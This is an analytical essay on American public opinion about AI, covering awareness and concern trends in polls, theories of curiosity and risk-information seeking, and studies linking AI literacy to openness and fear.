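*The awareness series starts in 2022. Both 2026 surveys took place before the events of that summer and autumn.*

Awareness rose steadily, by seven points a year from 2022 to 2025. It then seemed to stop rising, perhaps partly because the question changed. Pew Research Center put a short preamble before the question through 2025 but dropped it in 2026, so the 2025 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable. The share of adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28 percent in August 2024 to 44 percent in February 2026, which suggests that awareness was still growing.

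Concern rose in a single jump. It was 38 percent in the survey of December 12 to 18, 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. That was practically the same as a year earlier, although the 2021 question was worded slightly differently and included a definition of AI (Pew Research Center, 2026). By early August 2023, concern had risen by 14 points. The extinction statement came out in those months, but so did a great deal of other news about AI, and many people tried a chatbot for the first time. The polls cannot be used to separate these causes, but they suggest that the release of ChatGPT did not alarm people immediately.

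For the next three years, concern stayed between 50 and 52 percent while the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 15 points. This does not fit very well with PauseAI's account, in which fear eventually follows awareness, although the delay could be longer than three years. It also does not match the decline that Downs described. But this evidence alone does not refute either account. Pew asks about AI in daily life, and a person can dismiss the risk of extinction while worrying about fake videos. Pew also does not measure attention, and people may remain concerned about something they seldom think about.

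Pew's question is also limited because it records only the balance between concern and excitement. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Stable results could therefore hide growing fear among people who were already concerned.

Polls that ask about harm have moved more than Pew's series. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also improved for two years, then slipped from 31 to 27 percent, which is still above its level in 2023 and 2024.

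Birnbaum reports that the share of people in Quinnipiac's polls who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, reaching 55 percent in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share in Pew's surveys who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by only two points. These results are compatible if many people who were already uneasy now expect actual harm.

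Expectations about jobs probably explain part of this, because they worsened in all three series:

| Pollster | Earlier | 2026 | What people expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 64% (2024) | 71% | Fewer US jobs over the next 20 years |
| Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% | Fewer US jobs over the next 10 years |
| Quinnipiac | 56% (2025) | 70% | Fewer job opportunities |

*Quinnipiac's figure for 2025 comes from subtracting the reported 14-point rise.*

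Quinnipiac polled in March 2026, Gallup in May and Pew in June, so the incidents and resignations of the summer and autumn cannot have caused this shift.

The effect of the later events is harder to measure. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, which started in March 2026, the share calling AI's impact on society negative rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest so far. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error for the difference is nearly four points, even before weighting adds to it. The Straits Times, which reported these results, nevertheless described growing worry, as did YouGov, whose headline from the same week called concerns "rising quickly".

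The Straits Times also reports that 69 percent of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. This high level of attention resembles Downs's alarmed discovery, but without the euphoric enthusiasm. Seventy-three percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and many respondents doubted that the companies could regulate themselves. Most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, which may mean they have more faith in the government, though people can want officials to act without being confident that they will succeed.

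Worry was already widespread about a year before the incidents. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 47 percent said AI was bad for humanity, fewer than a third said it was not, and 67 percent believed AI would have consequences beyond human control. The 47 percent cannot be compared with the 39 percent in the September 2026 poll, which asked about society rather than humanity.

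### Why averages do not show individual stages

Pew's national average was stable from 2023 to 2026, but opinion shifted within groups. According to McClain and Park, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited was 31 percent in 2021, 42 percent in 2023 and 55 percent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it rose from 41 to 59 percent and then fell in each later survey, to 47 percent. Viewed separately, the younger group would seem to be in the middle of a period of alarm and the older group well past one. Republicans and Democrats also moved in opposite directions.

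The same thing can happen between individuals. Let *c* be the share of people who are concerned in the first year. By the next year, a share *p* of the unconcerned have become concerned and a share *q* of the concerned have stopped worrying. The total then changes by

(1 − *c*) × *p* − *c* × *q*.

In Pew's surveys, concern rose from 50 percent in 2025 to 52 percent in 2026. This could mean that 4 percent of the unconcerned became concerned and nobody else changed their mind, a change in 2 people out of 100. It could also mean that 44 percent of the unconcerned became concerned while 40 percent of the concerned stopped being concerned, a change in 42 people out of 100. The poll results would be the same in both cases.

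The average can stay flat even if everybody goes through stages. Suppose each person becomes alarmed, stays alarmed for two years and then gets bored, but people start at different times. The average does not move as long as the number getting bored matches the number becoming alarmed. A rising average doesn't prove that stages exist either, because people might change their minds once and not change them back.

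Age groups are also hard to compare over time because their members change. People aged 18 to 22 in 2026 were 13 to 17 in 2021, too young for Pew's survey, and they make up about five-twelfths of the 18-to-29 group. Some of the growing worry among young adults may come from people who were already worried when they entered the group.

This effect is too small to explain the fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64 since 2023. About a fifth of the group, those who were 47 to 49 in 2023, are new. If 48 percent of them were concerned, as in their old age group in 2023, and nobody had changed their mind, the share of the whole group who were concerned would have dropped from 59 to about 57 percent, but it dropped to 47 percent. Many people in this group have probably become less concerned, unless the samples differed by chance.

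Falling averages like this one are evidence about individuals, because concern in a group of the same people could not fall if fear only ever replaced disbelief. The decline among people aged 50 to 64 and the nine-point fall in Gallup's harm figure between 2023 and 2025 suggest that a fair number of people become less worried. This counts against a strict version of PauseAI's sequence, in which people who have become afraid stay afraid. PauseAI's wording is looser ("often"), and neither survey question was about extinction, so the sequence could still hold for that danger.

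### What a panel study would add

Researchers have to question the same people more than once to see how individuals change, and most opinion series do not do this. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports surveys of Americans from 2021 and 2023 that excluded anyone who had taken part before, to make the samples comparable. This is a good way to measure change in a country, but it cannot show who changed. Some members of Pew's panel have presumably answered the concern question in more than one year, but the published percentages treat each year separately.

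The Annenberg Public Policy Center's repeat interviews in 2026 come closest to the evidence that the stage accounts require. Among people who answered both times, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Opposition to new data centers in their own area rose by 12.5 points (95 percent confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), and a different mix of respondents cannot explain this rise. Americans became much more hostile to something concrete and nearby within a few months while their expectations for the country hardly changed, which is difficult to describe as a single public advancing from one stage to the next.

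The center's figures still do not show how many people moved in each direction, because opposite changes also cancel out in an average of individual changes. A researcher would need a table that counts, for each answer in the first survey, how many people gave each answer in the second. The researcher could then test PauseAI's account directly by comparing the number who went from disbelief to fear with the number who went the other way. Two interviews can show only one step, so testing a sequence of three stages takes at least three interviews, spaced far apart because the fear supposedly comes late. More interviews also help distinguish careless answers from real changes, since a person who ticked the wrong box will probably return to the old answer next time.

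Even a small panel can reveal changes that averages miss. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-assessed dependence on AI rose, while both their positive and negative attitudes to it weakened. A survey question about whether concern outweighs excitement could miss this change, because both weakened together. The result looks more like the boredom Downs describes than the late fear PauseAI describes, except that these people were relying on AI more. The sample is small, so the result is only a hint about the wider public.

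Panels also have weaknesses that can create the appearance of stages. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports on yearly interviews about AI in museums, which began with 23 people in 2023 and had 19 left in 2026. Both researchers who worked on museum collections dropped out, including one of the strongest opponents of AI, so resistance in the group seemed to soften partly because an opponent had left. The study also warns that yearly interviews may lead participants to pay more attention to AI and to present their experience as a coherent story of growth. Dropout is less of a problem for the Annenberg panel, since 93 percent of its members returned for the second survey, but repeated questions could have made them more attentive to AI than other Americans.

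## What does curiosity do?

Nearly every American has heard of AI, but only some go on to learn more about it. One reason they do may be curiosity, the wish to know something for its own sake. Another may be worry about AI's dangers. Psychologists and communication researchers have theories about both, and a few studies have begun to apply them to AI.

### The information gap

*The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Under this influential theory, someone who knows nothing about AI and doesn't want to know anything about it has no such gap, and so feels no curiosity.

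*The Psychology of Curiosity*, Smus's summary of Loewenstein's article, explains that people therefore tend to think about what they know when they know little about a subject, and about what is missing when they know more. Someone who can name the capitals of five US states probably thinks of herself as knowing five capitals, while someone who can name 45 is more likely to be bothered by the five she doesn't know. At some point in between, people's attention switches to the gap in their knowledge, and their curiosity rises. It falls again as the gap closes, unless they decide they want to know more than they first intended.

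Loewenstein's article includes experiments that fit this account. In one, people guessed which US states lie farthest east, north and south, and learned at once whether they were right. They became more curious than people who had not guessed, presumably because a wrong guess is hard to ignore. In another, people could uncover the squares of a grid. They uncovered more when each square showed part of a single animal than when each showed a different animal, so they were more curious when the squares formed a single picture.

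Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, make the theory more formal. They describe a person's state of mind as a list of the questions she is aware of. Each question has a set of possible answers, a probability she gives each answer, and a weight for how much attention she gives the question. A person can then be in one of three situations with a question such as whether an AI company can always shut down its own agents. She may know the answer. She may have wondered about it and not know, which is an information gap. Or she may never have thought of the question, so its weight is zero and she can't be curious about it.

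Loewenstein measures the size of a gap in bits, a unit from information theory. If a person gives the possible answers the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, her uncertainty is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*. A woman who sees a 50 percent chance that AI will take her job has an uncertainty of 1 bit. If she sees a 10 percent chance, it is about 0.47 bits, and if she is certain either way, it is zero. On this measure alone, people who are undecided about a danger should be more curious about it than people who are sure that it is real or sure that it is not. But curiosity also depends on things that bits do not measure. In a murder mystery, to use Loewenstein's example, some facts make readers more curious because they make the plot more vivid.

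To make people curious, a question must probably also seem answerable. In *Knowability predicts curiosity and learning*, Recht and Yeung start from the classic observation that people are most curious when they know a moderate amount, and connect it to whether the answer seems knowable. This could matter for the gravest AI risks, because many people may think nobody can know whether AI will end humanity, and may therefore be less curious about that than about whether a particular video is fake.

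The theory implies that polls of awareness are a poor guide to curiosity. When Pew asks how much people have heard about AI, it does not learn which questions about AI they have in mind.

### Curiosity for pleasure and curiosity as discomfort

Loewenstein's account makes curiosity sound unpleasant, like hunger, but people also seek it out when they buy crossword puzzles and detective novels. Later researchers therefore distinguish two types. Interest-type curiosity is the desire to know for the pleasure of learning, and deprivation-type curiosity is the desire to end the discomfort of not knowing. Noordewier and van Dijk (2020), in *Deprivation and discovery motives determine how it feels to be curious*, trace both to the same information gap. Curious people want both to reduce their uncertainty and to discover something new, and how curiosity feels depends on which motive is stronger.

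Two people who read that AI agents have escaped from a test could be curious in different ways. One finds it fascinating and reads on to see how the agents did it. The other keeps wondering whether it could happen again and reads on to get rid of the thought.

Psychologists measure the two types as lasting traits, with separate questionnaires. For *Epistemic curiosity, feeling-of-knowing, and exploratory behaviour* (2005), 265 university students filled in one questionnaire on general curiosity about knowledge and another on curiosity as a feeling of deprivation. They also read 12 general knowledge questions, said whether they knew each answer, had it on the tip of their tongue or did not know it, and could then look at any of the answers. Trait scores describe how curious a person usually is, while Loewenstein's theory is mainly about what makes a person curious at a given moment, so studies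 of these traits test his theory only indirectly.

### The planned risk information seeking model

Curiosity is only one reason to look for information about a danger. The planned risk information seeking model, introduced by the communication researcher Lee Ann Kahlor in 2010, covers several others. Deline and Kahlor (2019), in *Planned Risk Information Avoidance*, describe its parts. Suppose a translator reads that AI may take over much of her work. The model follows her through these steps:

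1. Perceived risk. She judges how likely it is that she will lose work and how bad that would be.
2. Feelings. The judgement leads to an emotional reaction, which researchers usually measure as worry, anger or a feeling of uncertainty.
3. Information insufficiency. She compares what she thinks she knows about the risk with what she thinks she needs to know. Both her judgement of the risk and her feelings are supposed to affect this gap.
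4. Attitude. She considers whether looking for information is worthwhile.
5. Social norms. She senses whether people who matter to her expect her to be informed.
6. Perceived control. She judges whether she is able to find and understand the information.
7. Intention to seek. All of this together determines how strongly she intends to look for information.

The first three steps build on one another, while attitude, norms and control act alongside them. In studies of other risks, the model explained 34 to 64 percent of the differences between people in their intention to seek information, which is a lot for a psychological model. Social norms were often the strongest predictor, and perceived control was often among the weakest. If this also holds for AI, whether the translator reads up on it probably depends more on her colleagues' expectations than on how easy she finds the subject.

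Information insufficiency is the amount of knowledge a person thinks they need minus the amount they think they have. Suppose the translator rates her knowledge of what AI means for her job at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and thinks she needs 70 to decide whether to retrain. Her insufficiency is 40. A colleague who is about to retire also rates his knowledge at 30 but thinks he needs only 35, so his insufficiency is 5. A third translator, who has followed the subject for years, might be at 75 and want 80. The model treats the second and third translators alike on this point because both have a gap of 5, although one knows little and the other a lot.

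Learning can widen the gap. If the first translator reads a few articles and rates her knowledge at 50, her insufficiency falls to 20. But the articles may also convince her that the subject is more complicated than she thought. If she now wants to reach 95, her insufficiency rises to 45. This is the change of aim that Loewenstein describes.

Deline and Kahlor see a weakness in this measure because it assumes that people want accurate knowledge. People may instead want to seem calm in front of others or to keep their existing beliefs, and may feel they know enough once they meet that goal.

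### Does worry make people look for information about AI?

Ai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the planned risk information seeking model (PRISM)*, tested the model on the topic of AI. They measured its components, including negative feelings, information insufficiency and the intention to seek information about AI. They also measured individual differences in the two types of curiosity and in information innovativeness, which is roughly a person's readiness to try new information technology. They estimated which of these go together with insufficiency and with intention.

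Apart from the individual differences, the results mostly fit the model. The one important exception was negative feelings. They were associated with lower information insufficiency, although the model predicts the opposite, and had no significant relationship with the intention to seek information.

| Trait or feeling | Information insufficiency | Intention to seek information |
|---|---|---|
| Interest-type curiosity | Higher | Higher |
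| Deprivation-type curiosity | No significant link | No significant link |
| Information innovativeness | Lower | Higher |
| Negative feelings | Lower | No significant link |

*Each cell gives the direction of the link that Ai and colleagues found.*

In this study, people who felt worse about AI felt less need for information about it and did not plan to look for more. In the case of AI, this does not support the common assumption that worry makes people look for information. That assumption may lead campaigners to try to alarm the public before teaching them about a danger.

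The translator example shows two ways that bad feelings about AI could go with a smaller gap. People who feel bad about AI may rate their own knowledge higher, perhaps because what they know is the reason they feel bad. Or they may set a lower aim for how much they know, because they have decided they don't need to know more to reject the technology. The first group may be well informed, while the second has stopped listening. We can't distinguish these cases from the difference between the two ratings, but we could by looking at each rating separately.

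The result for curiosity doesn't fit a direct application of Loewenstein's theory to AI. He explains curiosity as deprivation, yet only the pleasure-seeking type was linked to wanting information. His theory could still be right. The questionnaire measures a general trait, and a person who seldom minds not knowing things might still mind not knowing whether AI will take her job. The two types of curiosity also tend to overlap, and an analysis that includes both may attribute most of their shared effect to one of them. A link that isn't significant may also be real but too small for the study to detect.

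The result for innovativeness raises a different doubt about the model. People who readily try new technology felt less need for information but intended to seek more of it, so for them, at least, an intention to learn doesn't depend on feeling uninformed. They probably follow AI news because they enjoy it.

A survey of intentions also has limits that no analysis can remove. Deline and Kahlor point out that intentions may be only weakly related to what people do, and that studies using the model have concentrated on intentions. Measuring everything at the same time also leaves the order of events unclear, because recent reading about AI may have made people more curious. Finally, "information about AI" covers both how to write better instructions for a chatbot and whether AI is dangerous. Interest-type curiosity could lead people to read mostly about the first.

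### Curiosity and anger among young Americans

The best figures on how many people are curious about AI come from Gallup's survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, reported in *The AI Paradox* (2026). Gallup ran it from February 24 to March 4, 2026, with the Walton Family Foundation, a charity that funds education, and GSV Ventures, an investment firm. Gallup drew the respondents from its probability panel and reached the 14-to-18-year-olds through their parents. The margin of error is 3.6 percentage points. Respondents said how far they agreed with sentences beginning "Artificial intelligence makes me ..."

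Curiosity was the most common of the five feelings, at 49 percent, followed by anxiety at 42 percent, anger at 31 percent, excitement at 22 percent and hope at 18 percent. Feelings differed widely between the 22 percent of the sample who use AI every day and the 19 percent who never use it.

| Feeling | All | Daily users | Occasional to weekly users (calculated) | Never use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
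| Curious | 49% | 69% | about 48% | 28% |
| Excited | 22% | 44% | about 20% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 18% | 38% | about 16% | 2% |
| Anxious | 42% | 28% | about 41% | 60% |
| Angry | 31% | 18% | about 27% | 59% |

*Share who agree or strongly agree. The calculated column follows from the other columns and the size of each group, and is approximate because the published figures are rounded.*

Chance cannot explain differences this large. The sample included roughly 350 daily users and 300 people who never use AI. The gap in curiosity between these groups is 41 points, and the margin of error for a difference between them is about 11 points after allowing for weighting. The calculated column also shows that feelings change gradually with use, since people who use AI, but not daily, fall between the two groups on every feeling.

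Curiosity, like hope in the Annenberg survey, may be either a cause or a result of using AI. The information-gap theory would predict that using AI makes people curious, because someone who has seen a chatbot get one question right and the next one wrong has something to wonder about. Anger may instead keep people from using AI. Not using AI seems unlikely to make people angry at it by itself, so anger seems more likely to be a cause of not using AI than a result.

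Other factors may affect both how much young people use AI and how they feel about it. Gallup found that children whose parents often use AI are much more likely to use it themselves, and these parents may also pass on a favorable view of it. Twenty-eight percent of school students said their school gives them AI tools for their work, so some presumably use AI because a teacher told them to. Comparing schools with and without AI tools would not rule out other causes, because Gallup found that students from lower-income households were more likely to be given the tools.

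Frequent use of AI has not kept young people enthusiastic about it. The share using AI daily or weekly was practically the same in 2026 as in 2025, but the share who were excited about it fell by 14 points and the share who were angry rose by 9. Among daily users, the share who were excited fell from 62 to 44 percent. Something other than the amount of use must have changed their feelings, although some of the daily users in 2026 were different people from those in 2025. Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026) notes that the survey asked about curiosity for the first time in 2026, so there is no trend for it yet.

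To separate these explanations, researchers could recruit people who have never used a chatbot, offer one to a random half, and ask everyone a few weeks later how curious, anxious and angry they are. They should also ask what people are curious about. A student who wants to try a new image generator and a student anxiously wondering whether she will find a job could both agree that "Artificial intelligence makes me curious", so the 49 percent probably includes both kinds of curiosity.

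### Science curiosity and political views

Curiosity may also affect which information people are willing to look at. This matters for AI because Democrats and Republicans now differ in how worried they are about it, and people often prefer information that agrees with their side.

Kahan, Landrum and colleagues studied curiosity about science in general in *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* (2017). According to PBS's *Scientific curiosity could bridge partisan divide, new study says*, they define science curiosity as the motivation to seek out scientific information, especially films and other media, for personal pleasure, which is close to interest-type curiosity. They developed a scale to measure it and compared how people with high and low scores treated information that went against their political leanings.

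Earlier research had found that people who are good at scientific reasoning are, if anything, more divided along party lines, perhaps because they are better at defending what they already think. But when an experiment offered participants surprising evidence that challenged their views, highly curious people chose to read it, according to the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group of the Yale law professor Dan Kahan. PBS reports that they were also more likely to agree with such information.

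It is unclear whether this would carry over to AI. *Antidote for partisanship* (2017), a press release from Yale University, says it is unknown whether curiosity reduces partisanship on other controversial issues. The effect may be more likely to hold for AI than for other issues because the parties' positions on AI are recent and reversed within three years, so fewer people have probably tied their identity to one side. But the experiment offered people evidence that was surprising as well as unwelcome. If curious people were drawn to it because it was surprising, they may be less interested in a familiar warning about AI, even a well-supported one.

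### Why people avoid information

Some people actively avoid information, for example by changing the channel or asking friends to talk about something else. Deline and Kahlor distinguish this avoidance from inertia, which means doing nothing out of habit. A low intention to seek information about AI could mean that a person is avoiding the subject or that they never think of it.

Standard economic theory has trouble explaining why people avoid information, because a person can always ignore information that turns out to be useless. Yet Golman and Loewenstein point out that people decline free medical tests that could help them choose a treatment. They argue that finding something out draws a person's attention to it, so people look into questions they like thinking about and avoid the ones they don't, which is known as the ostrich effect. *The demand for and avoidance of information* adds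 that learning something for certain affects people more, at least at that moment, than suspecting it. A person can be curious about something and also want to avoid it, and sometimes they choose not to find out.

On this theory, avoidance should be most common among people who already expect bad news. A young graduate who suspects that AI will do the job she trained for may not want to read a forecast of entry-level hiring, even if it would help her plan. This could partly explain why bad feelings about AI did not go with an intention to learn more in the study by Ai and colleagues, but participants may also have felt that they had heard enough.

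Research on other risks is mixed on whether negative feelings make people avoid information. Deline and Kahlor cite a 2012 study in which people with more negative feelings about a risk were less inclined to avoid information, and people with more positive feelings were more inclined to. Yet they also expect anxiety and fright in particular to lead to avoidance, because these emotions make people want to get away. Grouping worry, anger and fear as "negative feelings" may therefore hide effects that cancel out. Another reason to separate them is that, in Gallup's figures, anger among young Americans rose by nine points in a year while anxiety stayed the same.

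Deline and Kahlor also suggest that avoidance depends on how likely people think a danger is. People who consider it very unlikely see no reason to read about it, and people who consider it almost certain do not want to face it, so those in between should avoid it least. If this holds for AI, people who think it will almost certainly destroy humanity would avoid the subject more than people who see a moderate risk. This is only a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by offering people a choice of articles, some about AI danger, and recording which ones they open, but not by asking people how worried they are.

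## Do people who know more about AI worry more or less?

Curiosity leads some people to learn more about AI, which could either calm or alarm them. Older research on technology and risk suggests that people see a technology as riskier when they don't understand it or when they dread it. A newer theory suggests that understanding AI makes people less eager to use it.

### Ignorance, dread and awe

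Critics gave the name "deficit model" to the common assumption that people distrust a technology because they don't know enough about it. If that is right, teaching them the facts should reduce their fear. Companies and governments reason this way when they answer public opposition with an information campaign.

Many people still assume that those who know more about AI want to use it more. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups, including LinkedIn users and business students, whether people who know more about AI want to use it more or less. Between 64 and 74 percent of each group said more. The researchers also questioned 36 senior executives at a large European insurance company, all of whom would have aimed new AI products at customers who know a lot about AI.

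Knowing more about AI may not reduce worry, because people can fear a technology they understand well. Learning how self-driving software works would probably not reassure the Minnesota truck driver who worries about losing his job, because he fears the software will work well enough to replace him.

*Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes surveys in which people rated dangers such as nuclear power, pesticides and skiing on many qualities. Most of these qualities fell into two groups. The first was dread, which people feel about dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. The second was how unknown a danger seems, which depends on whether it is new, hard to observe, slow to cause harm or poorly understood by scientists. Laypeople's risk ratings depended mostly on dread, while experts' ratings followed the number of deaths per year. College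 students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, and experts ranked it 20th.

AI probably scores high on both dread and the unknown. Knowledge might make it less mysterious, but someone who learns how a chatbot works has no particular reason to think that people will keep control of its successors. Slovic's finding that unfamiliar dangers seem riskier is also about differences between dangers, so it doesn't prove that people who know less about one danger fear it more than others do.

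Tully and colleagues theorize that awe makes people want to use AI. Writing a poem or comforting someone seems to require human qualities, such as feelings or a sense of humor, so people who don't know how a program does this find it magical. People who know that the program works by matching patterns feel less awe. The theory is about willingness to use AI, and a person can be keen to use it and still fear it.

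### Self-rated and tested knowledge

"Knowing about AI" can refer to how much people say they know, how well they do on a test, how often they use AI, or whether they work on it professionally. These measures are often correlated, but not closely enough to use one in place of another.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, compared self-ratings with test results among 288 current and future schoolteachers in Taiwan. The teachers rated themselves on 15 statements, such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", and answered 25 multiple-choice questions, including one about which classroom task calls for a chatbot setting that makes its answers more varied. The scores correlated only weakly, with some teachers overestimating their knowledge and others underestimating it. The teachers had volunteered, so the exact mix may differ among teachers in general,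 but asking people how much they know is clearly a poor substitute for testing them. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, cite a 2020 study of Australians, most of whom understood AI reasonably well even when they said they lacked knowledge.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which people with less formal education were more apprehensive about AI. The deficit model predicts this, but education also affects people's income and the kind of work they do, so the finding is weak evidence that knowing about AI reduces worry. In their review, Biały and colleagues found that people with practical experience of a particular application tend to have a better opinion of it, but they call the evidence on AI literacy "nuanced".

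### The studies by Tully, Longoni and Appel

Tully and colleagues first compared 27 countries. They measured AI literacy with Tortoise Media's index of AI talent, which combines the number of people in AI-related jobs with programming activity and coursework. They measured openness to AI with an Ipsos survey from late 2021 that asked people whether they agreed with four statements, such as that AI products make their life easier. Agreement was about 6 percentage points lower for each doubling of a country's talent score, or just under 4 points lower after adjusting for income, education and life expectancy.

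This comparison is weak evidence about individuals. The index largely counts specialists, and a country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI. A frightened person could also agree with one of the four statements, that AI products will "profoundly change my daily life".

The other six studies tested individuals. For three of them, the researchers wrote a 25-question test on where companies use AI, how it works, how to use it well and what the law requires. For the other three, they took 17 skills from an academic definition of AI literacy, had two chatbots each write a question for every skill, and chose the better one. Each person's literacy score was the number of correct answers.

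| Study | Participants | Questions in the test | Measure of openness to AI | Change in openness per extra correct answer | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25 | How far they would let AI write their assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | 5% |
| 3 | 401 online workers | 17 | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −0.09 | 8% |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | 25 | Preference for AI over a human in 5 tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | 10% |
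| 5 | 1,000 online participants | 17 | Agreement with the four Ipsos statements (1–7) | −0.04 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | 25 | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | 4% |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | 17 | Preference for AI over a human in 10 tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the task | not calculated |

*The last column follows from the published test statistics and is approximate.*

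People with lower AI literacy scores were more open to AI in every study, apart from some tasks in Study 7, but the size of the link varied a lot. In Study 4, someone with 9 correct answers scored about 0.9 points higher on the seven-point openness scale than someone with 18. In Study 5, which asked about AI products in general, literacy explained almost none of the differences in openness between people. On the scale in Studies 4, 6 and 7, anything below 4 means preferring the human, so a person with low literacy could be more open to AI than others and still not want it to do the task.

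In Study 4, Tully and colleagues tested whether people with lower AI literacy are more open to AI because it seems magical to them. They asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People with lower literacy agreed more, and this accounted for roughly a tenth to three tenths of the link between literacy and openness. In Study 5, the researchers added questions about awe and found a similar chain from low literacy to seeing AI as magical, then to awe and openness. But this kind of analysis cannot show that awe makes people open to AI, because liking AI might equally make people see it as magical.

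The better evidence for the theory comes from varying the tasks. In Study 6, the gap in openness to AI between people with low and high literacy was smaller for tasks that seem to need fewer distinctly human qualities. In Study 7, the researchers randomly assigned people to judge one of two sets of tasks from the same fields. In news, for example, one set included writing an opinionated editorial and the other included checking facts and sources. People with lower literacy were more open to AI doing tasks like the editorial, but less open to it doing tasks like fact-checking. The theory predicted that the link between lower literacy and openness would weaken when AI doing a task doesn't seem magical, but here it reversed. Tully and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that people with high literacy think AI is more capable, which matters more when awe plays no part.

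### Being more afraid and more open

Study 5, the most relevant to worry, asked participants to rate four fears, including that AI will turn against humans and that it will make humans obsolete. People with lower AI literacy were more afraid, as the deficit model predicts, but the link was weak. Each additional correct answer went with 0.09 points less fear on a seven-point scale, and literacy explained about 1 percent of the differences in fear.

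People with low AI literacy were also more open to AI products and thought AI less capable. So, at least in this study, the deficit model held for fear but not for use. When Tully and colleagues adjusted for fear and perceived capability, the link between low literacy and openness became stronger, as we would expect if people with low literacy are open to AI despite being more afraid of it.

Answering habits could also explain part of this odd combination. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire contains. If they also do worse on knowledge tests, they will seem more afraid, more awed and more open. In Study 5, participants rated fear, magic, awe and openness by saying how strongly they agreed with statements or how well the statements applied, and people with low scores gave higher ratings on all four. Participants rated capability on a different scale, from "definitely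 incapable" to "definitely capable", and people with low scores gave lower ratings. But a tendency to agree can't explain the results of studies in which people chose between a human and AI.

Tully and colleagues did not try to change anyone's AI literacy, because meaningfully raising it takes time and motivation. So their results don't show that a course on AI would make people less open to AI or less afraid of it.

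### A reanalysis of Study 3

In Study 3, participants reported how often in the past six months they had used image generators, productivity tools, website designers, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. Tully and colleagues averaged the five answers. Because the study asked about past use, its results depend less on how people imagine a future product.

Inouzhe Valdes (2026) argues in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* that this average mixes how often people use a tool with whether they have ever tried it. About two-thirds of participants had used a writing assistant, with use ranging from once to weekly. For each of the other tools, 65 to 78 percent of participants had never used it, so those questions mostly separate people who have tried a tool from people who haven't. Because four of the five answers are about these less-used tools, they dominate the average.

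He therefore analyzed writing assistants separately. He used an ordered logit, a model for answers that can be ranked but are not necessarily evenly spaced. For example, the step from "never" to "once or twice" may differ in size from the step from monthly to weekly use. The model estimates how the odds of giving a higher answer change when a person's test score rises by one standard deviation, here about 2.3 correct answers. He ran it with two sets of controls, which are other differences between people that the model holds constant.

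| Controls | Writing assistants | The four other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Age, income, gender, general knowledge and desire for autonomy (401 people) | −0.090 (p = .387) | −0.377 (p < .001) |
| The original study's controls, which include technology readiness but not age or income (379 people) | −0.290 (p = .010) | −0.502 (p < .001) |

In the first row, a one-standard-deviation rise in literacy is linked to 31 percent lower odds of more frequent use for the other tools and 9 percent lower odds for writing assistants. The link for writing assistants could easily be due to chance, which alone would produce one at least as strong about 39 percent of the time. With the original controls, though, this link is significant too, and Inouzhe Valdes declines to conclude that it is truly zero.

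The evidence that the two kinds of tool differ is also weaker than the p-values suggest. The coefficients differ by 0.29 in the first row, with a margin of error of roughly 0.24, and by 0.21 in the second, with a margin of roughly 0.26. These margins are approximate because the same people answered both kinds of question. Inouzhe Valdes chose this split after the data were public. His criticism does not apply to the other studies, which measured openness differently.

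People who are keen on technology tend both to know more about AI and to use it more, which partly hides a negative link between knowledge and use. The link looks stronger when technology readiness is held constant, so that people are compared with others who are equally keen.

Careless answers may be another reason the link is stronger for rare tools. Someone who clicks at random does badly on the test and also appears to have used several tools that most people have never tried. Random clicks would matter less for writing assistants, which many people use. Only four people failed the attention check in Study 3, but a single check does not catch every careless respondent.

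Either way, the result may be out of date, because Tully and colleagues submitted their article in May 2024. Pew Research Center found that 23 percent of Americans had used ChatGPT in 2024 and 44 percent in 2026, although it changed the question slightly. A chatbot that people use every week at work may no longer seem magical to anyone.

### Using AI often

Frequent users of AI are more hopeful about it, but only in some respects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed Americans in June and July 2026 and divided them by their AI use in the past month into non-users, light users (once to a few times) and heavy users (many times or almost every day).

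| Share expecting a negative impact over the next 10 years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
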